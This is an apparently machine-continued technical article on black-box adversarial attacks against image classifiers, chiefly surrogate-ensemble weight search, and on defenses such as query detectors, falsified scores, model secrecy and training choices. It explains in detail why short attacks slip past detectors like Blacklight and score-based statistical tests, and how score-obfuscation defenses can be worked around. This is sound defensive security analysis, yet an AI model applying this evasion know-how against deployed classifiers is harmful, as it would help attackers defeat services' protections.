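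An upload filter could usefully count refusals as well. If the VGG-19 figures applied here, an attacker who tried each image only once would trigger 46 refusals for every 54 images that got through, while most honest users trigger hardly any. Suspending accounts after a few refusals would therefore make this attack harder. A general labeling service can't do the same, because a failed attempt there usually returns a correct label for an ordinary-looking photograph.

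### The first query and the second

A detector that compares queries has nothing to compare the first one with, so at best it can flag the second query of every search. If it always did this and the service refused to answer flagged queries, the attacker would keep only the successes from first queries.

| Test by Cai and colleagues | Success on first query | Success after searching | Share of successes the detector would prevent |
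|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, targeted | 54% | 96% | 44% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 75.5% | 99.4% | 24% |
| Three victims, untargeted | Over 94% | 99.8% to 100% | 6% at most |

Even perfect detection would thus let through more than half of the successful attacks on VGG-19 and nearly all of the successful untargeted ones. It would still meaningfully help a service that mainly worries about an attacker with one particular image. Stronger surrogates reduce this benefit because fewer attacks need a second query.

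Real detectors may take longer. In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, Blacklight, which compares image fingerprints from all accounts, detected most attacks after two to six queries. On VGG-19, the successful attacks that needed a weight search took between five and six queries on average, including the first. An alarm at the second query would prevent nearly all of these successes, but an alarm at the seventh would probably come too late for most.

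An early alarm is likely because the first two images of a search differ by at most 32 in any pixel value, twice the perturbation budget. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested other attacks on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbation budgets, Blacklight still detected all of them at a budget of about 25.

But those attacks made many queries, and a single close pair among them was enough for detection. Weight search may produce only two or three images. To get closer to this case, Li, Shan and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each of their attacks. Blacklight detected 95% of the shortened NES attacks that used scores and 91% of the shortened HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary Attacks and 31% of the NES attacks that used labels alone. Evenly spaced queries are less alike than consecutive ones, so these rates may understate how often Blacklight would detect an attack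 that makes only ten queries.

The closest available comparison is a simulated PGD attack, which averaged 3.1 queries and which Blacklight detected 81% of the time. But consecutive images in that simulation are only one PGD step apart, while BASES runs ten steps before each query. Each step can move a pixel value by 4.8, so between queries a value could in principle go from 16 below its original to 16 above it. Most values probably move much less, because the weights barely change between queries. The two images in each pair of weight updates should also be very similar, so the third query may be easier to flag than the second.

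No one seems to have published a test of a detector against weight search. The evaluations of Blacklight, query provenance analysis and the newest detector (June 2026) did not include BASES. A simple experiment would run BASES on a victim protected by Blacklight and record which query triggers the first alarm and whether the attack has already succeeded by then. Until someone does this, any claim that Blacklight stops weight search relies on its performance against other attacks, most of which use many more queries.

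### Detectors that wait for more evidence

Some newer detectors are more accurate because they analyze a series of queries, but this delays detection. Query provenance analysis, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack. They calculate that an attacker who stopped just before detection and resumed after each daily reset would need 333 days for an average attack of 6,721 queries. At that rate, a three-query attack would end on the first day, and a search that uses all 50 of its queries would end on the third.

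The detector from June 2026 adds a new kind of evidence: how the victim's scores change over time. In a query attack, each image depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score of the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. Pictures from a surveillance camera may look just as similar to one another, but nobody chose them in response to the model's answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a detector that works in two phases:

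1. It collects queries that resemble one another into groups, using a loose standard of similarity so that few attacks escape.
2. When a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the label that the model gave the first image and follows that label's probability through the group. A statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, then checks whether each score is related to earlier ones.

The Ljung–Box test computes

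$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat{\rho}_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ is unlikely if the scores are unrelated. The detector flags a group when the probability of such a large value arising by chance is below 2.5%. If the test considers only neighboring scores, $Q$ has to exceed about 5.0.

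If the score of the original label falls steadily over 15 queries, the correlation between neighboring scores is 0.8, which gives a $Q$ of about 11.7, so the detector flags the group. If the attack takes three queries and the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the middle score equals the average, so the correlation and $Q$ are both zero. No other set of three scores would trigger an alarm either. The largest possible $Q$ for three scores is 3.3 when the test compares scores one query apart. Including scores two queries apart raises the maximum to 3.75, but it also raises the threshold to about 7.4. A test of this kind therefore cannot detect an attack as short as a typical weight search, even if the minimum of 15 queries were lowered.

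In experiments with five attacks, none of which used surrogates, the detector identified attack sequences within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Few successful weight searches take that many queries. When Cai and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 on 100 images with the competition's target labels, the longest successful search took 13 queries. On TinyImageNet, 1,000 successful searches against one of the ResNeXt victims took a median of one query and a maximum of 26.

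For VGG-19, an average of 3.0 queries per success means that at most one success in seven took 15 or more queries, and at most one in 22 took 45 or more. These detectors would therefore mainly observe searches that would have failed anyway.

### False alarms on similar pictures

A detector could raise the alarm sooner, but it might then flag honest users, who also submit similar pictures. A fixed camera may send hundreds of almost identical stills, and the first two can be even more alike than the first two queries of an attack.

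The 2026 study measured this problem with 100 sequences of 50 camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its usual settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. After the researchers tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the camera sequences, but it detected only 53 out of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. Their own detector flagged every attack sequence and none of the camera sequences.

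A more realistic test mixed attack queries with ordinary images and camera stills. On ImageNet, an average of 6% of the queries flagged by the new detector were not part of an attack, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its usual settings. Most of Blacklight's false alarms involved the stills. On CIFAR-10, the new detector raised no false alarms.

PIHA, which also compares individual images, has the same weakness as Blacklight. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test on video frames of faces, PIHA wrongly flagged 23.66% of the frames and Blacklight 31.68%. At Blacklight's rate, a customer who submits one still every minute would have about 456 of 1,440 images refused each day.

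A service that acts on the second similar image may stop a weight search, but it will also refuse many legitimate camera images. If it waits for 15 or more similar images, it can tell cameras from attackers, but most successful searches will already be over. The right choice depends on the service's traffic. An app that identifies plants from single photographs might accept early alarms, while a company that analyzes camera footage could hardly use them.

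How much a false alarm harms a customer also depends on how the service responds. Blacklight refuses individual queries, which suits early detection because refusing the second query is enough to interrupt a search. Banning an account would be much harder to justify on the evidence of two similar pictures. A service could also exempt customers with cameras, but then it would have to prevent attackers from using exempt accounts.

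### Attackers who know about the detector

Attackers who adapt to a detector have defeated earlier designs, including Blacklight. The newer detectors have done better so far. In the 2026 study, two adaptive attacks on 20 images from each dataset never succeeded within 50,000 queries, even when the detector used only its similarity phase.

Query provenance analysis stopped most adaptive attacks, but on CIFAR-10 the success rate reached 20% for Square Attack and 18% for QEBA. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks can alter some images within ten queries, which is hard for the defense to detect. In their tests, the detector therefore did worst against attacks that finished early, and weight search finishes early on most images without trying to avoid detection.

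### Judging a single image

When an attack succeeds on its first query, a defender can detect it only from the image itself. Panebianco and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognize altered images without query history. They converted each image into a map of its fine and coarse patterns, then trained a separate detector for each of four attacks, using 150 altered images per attack.

They scored each detector by the area under its curve of true alarms against false alarms, which equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

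| Attack | Score | Share of altered images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 91% |
| SimBA, low-frequency version | 0.73 | 47% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 26% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 1% |

Square Attack probably scored high because it starts from random noise, which leaves visible traces among the fine patterns. ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, smooths its changes and uses a surrogate to decide where to put them. Its images were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Each detector was also trained on the attack it would face, an advantage that a real service could not count on.

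None of the four attacks computes its image on an ensemble, so the scores don't show how easy a BASES image would be to detect. Such an image may have recognizable patterns, since PGD pushes many pixel values to the edge of the perturbation budget. A service could test this by generating equal-weight images on public classifiers and training a detector on them. It would then have to try the detector on images from different surrogates and on the ordinary compressed and edited photographs its users upload.

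## What is gained by hiding the model or its scores

A service that cannot detect an attack in time can still try to limit the information available to the attacker. Its operator can hide the network's learned parameters, architecture, and training data, as well as the scores returned with each label. Weight search depends on some of these much more than on others.

| What the operator hides | How weight search copes |
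|---|---|
| Parameters | The attacker computes gradients on surrogates instead |
| Architecture | A varied ensemble often contains a similar network |
| Training data | Public models trained on similar data take its place, if there are any |
| Scores | The attacker can't tell which of two failed images came closer, but can still submit both |

### Parameters, architecture and training data

Hiding an ordinary classifier's parameters barely hinders weight search, which did no better when given the victim's exact gradients. Secrecy protects an adversarially trained model more, but how much depends on the attacker's surrogates. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, at a perturbation budget of 4. AutoAttack, with full access to the model, fooled it 26% of the time. BASES fooled it 1.3% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% with adversarially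 trained ones, including a smaller Swin.

The same surrogates cut the success rate of BASES against an ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, so keeping the training method secret still helps the defender somewhat.

The architecture is harder to keep secret than it seems. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes a "metamodel", a second network that takes a series of the victim's outputs and predicts its architecture family, training algorithm and training data. The metamodel worked even when the victim returned only a label, and on ImageNet it allowed more focused attacks. The attacker needs to do this only once per victim, so the extra work per image is small if there are many images to alter.

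Private training data may protect a model better, especially if its architecture also differs from the surrogates', but nobody seems to have tested a targeted weight search on such a victim.

### When the victim returns only a label

With hard-label access, weight search has no losses to compare. Cai and colleagues got around this by doing the comparisons on a different model:

1. They chose VGG-19 as a stand-in victim and ran the usual search against it with 20 surrogates, using its scores to update the ensemble weights.
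2. They did not stop when an image fooled VGG-19. They let the search continue and stored every image it produced.
3. They submitted the stored images to the real victim in order, until one produced the target label or none were left.

The real victim's answers have no effect on the images or on their order. They only tell the attacker when to stop.

The test used 100 images and six victims: MobileNet-V2, ResNet-34, ConvNeXt-Base, EfficientNet-B2, a RegNet and the transformer ViT-L-16. Targeted success was close to 100% on the first five. On ViT-L-16 it rose from 18% to 63% as the attacker worked through the stored images. The attack eventually succeeded on 45 of the 82 images where it had first failed, even though the search had been adapting to a convolutional network.

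Hiding scores prevents the attacker from steering the attack but still allows repeated attempts. The attacker loses much less than in a pure query attack. Xu and colleagues point out that ray search has to stay close to the decision boundary. Each stored image, by contrast, is a complete attack on its own.

Each of the six victims had at least one surrogate from the same model family. For ViT-L-16 this was ViT-B-16, the only transformer among the 20 surrogates, and giving it a twentieth of the weight was evidently not enough. The experiment has no matching run with scores on these six victims, so it can't show how much hiding the scores protected ViT-L-16. Scores could hardly have improved the attack on the other five.

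### Returning only the top few scores

Many services return scores for only a few labels. This hides almost nothing useful for an untargeted attack, which needs only the gap between the top two scores.

A targeted weight search stalls if the victim's shortened list of labels omits the target, but it is unclear how often this would happen. The target will rarely be listed for an unaltered photograph. But most or all of the surrogates already assign the target label to the first image the attacker submits, so even if that image doesn't fool the victim, the target may well be among the victim's top five labels. In that case, shortening the list would largely fail to hinder the search.

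Attacks without surrogates have made poor use of partial scores so far. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a victim that reveals only the top label and its score. Their version beat the earlier attack designed for this setting, but a hard-label attack that ignored the score mostly did better than theirs. They suspect that researchers haven't yet found good methods for this setting, so the result is only weak evidence that returning short lists of scores protects a model.

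### Reporting false scores

A service can also alter its scores rather than withhold them. The simplest way is to add random noise, but an attacker can often average it out by repeating queries. A defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) uses a fixed rule. In its first version, the top label's reported lead rises whenever its true lead falls slightly, so an attack that is making progress appears to be failing. An attacker who knows this can aim for a higher reported lead. In a later version, the reported lead moves in the opposite direction to the true lead over some ranges and in the same direction over others.

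Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that the later version also fails if the attacker reverses direction whenever progress stalls. On one ImageNet classifier, RegNet-Y, this lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defense is meant to mislead an attacker in both directions. It divides the possible values of the lead into intervals of width $\tau$, and each interval into many thin slices. If $L$ is the true lead and $b$ the bottom of its interval, the service reports

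$$L_{\text{reported}} = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) & \text{in every other slice} \\ b + h\tau - h(L-b) & \text{in the slices between} \end{cases}$$

As the true lead shrinks, the reported lead shrinks in the first kind of slice but grows in the second. The attacker can't tell which kind of slice an image falls into.

Fu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 6, $h$ to 0.3 and the width of a slice to 0.12. These values can be applied to the earlier example with three surrogates, assuming that "butterfly" and "primate" are the victim's top two labels:

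| Query | True lead of "butterfly" | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.38 |

The third image is much closer to success than the second, but the second looks better, so the attacker keeps the wrong weights. Any true lead between 0 and 3.6 shows up as more than 0.72, so every further improvement looks like a setback until the label changes.

Fu and colleagues tested the defense on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with untargeted Square Attacks of up to 2,500 queries, at a perturbation budget of about 13. They tried the standard attack and three variants adapted to such defenses. The table shows how many images the victim still labeled correctly.

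| Victim | No defense | AAA, strongest variant | Dashed Line, standard attack | Dashed Line, strongest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 36.8% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 41.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 56.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest attack variant against the Dashed Line Defense was simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts an image that appears less effective. This method is inefficient even without the defense, leaving WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, close to the 60.9% with the defense. The defense seems to work mainly by making the efficient methods unusable.

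Randomly choosing between the two formulas would be weaker than using fixed slices. The attacker could submit the same image until two different leads came back, and the larger one would always come from the formula that tracks real progress. Fu and colleagues put the average at five queries per image if both formulas are equally likely. The average should be three, because after the first query each repeat has an even chance of returning the other lead.

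The fixed version may have another gap. Fu and colleagues change only the top label's score. In a targeted attack, the attacker could ignore that score and compare the target label's score with those of the remaining labels, which are still accurate relative to one another. Their tests were all untargeted, so they don't show whether this would work.

### What false scores cost honest users

The Dashed Line Defense never changes the predicted label and needs almost no computation, but it can badly distort the confidence. For example, the formula turns a true lead of 5.9 into 0.03. With only two plausible labels, a confidence of 99.7% would then appear as 51%. This doesn't affect a customer who needs only the label, but one who sends uncertain images to a human reviewer would send many that the model had classified with high confidence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger $\tau$ makes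 the defense stronger and the scores less accurate.

A newer defense makes a similar trade. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the model's gradients to choose the false scores that would send an attacker in the least useful direction. With ViT-B/16 as the victim, this lowered the success rate of untargeted Square Attacks from 97.9% to 33.8% without changing the label. But it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 per image on average, about twice as much as AAA did.

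The defense slows an attacker down, but following these scores can still lead in roughly the right direction. For many images, the direction they implied was about 50 degrees from the true gradient, a cosine of 0.64. A surrogate's gradient can already be useful at a cosine of 0.05.

### Why the first query still gets through

Both defenses keep the predicted label, whatever scores the service returns, and that label decides whether an attack has succeeded. On VGG-19, 54% of the targeted attacks in Cai and colleagues' test succeeded with the first image, and the defenses would have stopped none of them.

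The mathematical guarantee for the Dashed Line Defense doesn't cover this case either. Fu and colleagues assume that the original photograph has a lead of at least $\tau$ and that each new image changes the lead by less than some amount $\epsilon$. For a version that picks the first formula at random with probability $p$, they prove that a standard attack succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

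even with unlimited queries. If $\tau$ is 6, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $p$ is one half, the exponent is 11 and the bound is about 0.05%. An attacker who creeps toward the boundary has to get past many slices, and almost any of them can become a trap. But an image made on 20 surrogates might take the lead from 8 to −2 in a single step. With a step that large, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

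Results from Javeri and colleagues fit this argument. On CIFAR-10, their defense reduced the success rate of one version of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, and the average number of queries per success fell from 112 to 11. The attacks that still worked were mostly those that finished early. This pattern did not hold for every model, since successful attacks on ViT-B/16 still took 257 queries on average. None of the attacks in either study used surrogates.

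False scores could still disrupt a weight search after the first query. At worst, the attacker would lose everything the search added, but the loss would probably be much smaller. A wrong comparison changes the weights only slightly, and the attacker can always fall back on stored images, which don't depend on the scores. Fu and colleagues say that their defense makes no difference against attacks that use only labels.

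To stop an attack that would succeed on its first query, a service has to change some of the labels it returns. Adding noise to every incoming image can do this, but it also affects honest users. In Fu and colleagues' tests, noise alone made WideResNet-50 mislabel 2.6% to 4.2% of the ordinary photographs it had labeled correctly without noise.

### Changing the model as well as hiding it

Training can change which images fool the model. Adversarial training does this but is very demanding. Zimmer and Karame looked for a less demanding method in the ordinary training settings: learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), momentum and batch size. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time, and tested them against a transfer attack and a query attack, both with a perturbation budget of 8. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default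 settings, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

The learning rate showed the conflict most clearly. The table gives the accuracy of a single model.

| Learning rate | Ordinary images | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness, meaning how gradually the loss changes as the image changes. A low learning rate produces a less smooth model, whose gradients are less similar to those of typical surrogates, so transferred adversarial images fail more often. But the model's decision boundary also tends to lie closer to the original image in some directions, which a query attack can find.

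After a search of 100 combinations of settings for a good compromise, the best single model had an accuracy of 87% on ordinary images, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Combining five models, each trained on a separate part of the data, raised these figures to 87%, 62% and 44%. Adversarial training was still clearly stronger against both attacks, with 86%, 69% and 68% for a single model, but it could take up to 40 hours on a graphics card.

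The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, and few operators would accept it. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%.

Neither attack in this study was a hybrid of transfer and queries. Weight search is one, but it gets most of its strength from transfer, so a defender worried about it should probably rely more on the transfer column.

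A more direct approach is to train the hidden model specifically against attacks from public ones. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) did this and tested the result with 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, its model kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images. These attacks relied on transfer alone, so it remains to be seen how well the model would resist an attacker who could also use queries to choose among many images.

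This kind of training works only if the model stays secret, because attackers could add a published or copied model to their ensembles. Zimmer and Karame's results also depend on the attacker using surrogates with default settings. Hiding a model therefore protects it more when it differs from public models in ways that affect the attack. For an ordinary classifier with similar public models, secrecy leaves the attacker with a somewhat less suitable ensemble and coarser feedback, but neither stopped the attack in most of the published tests.
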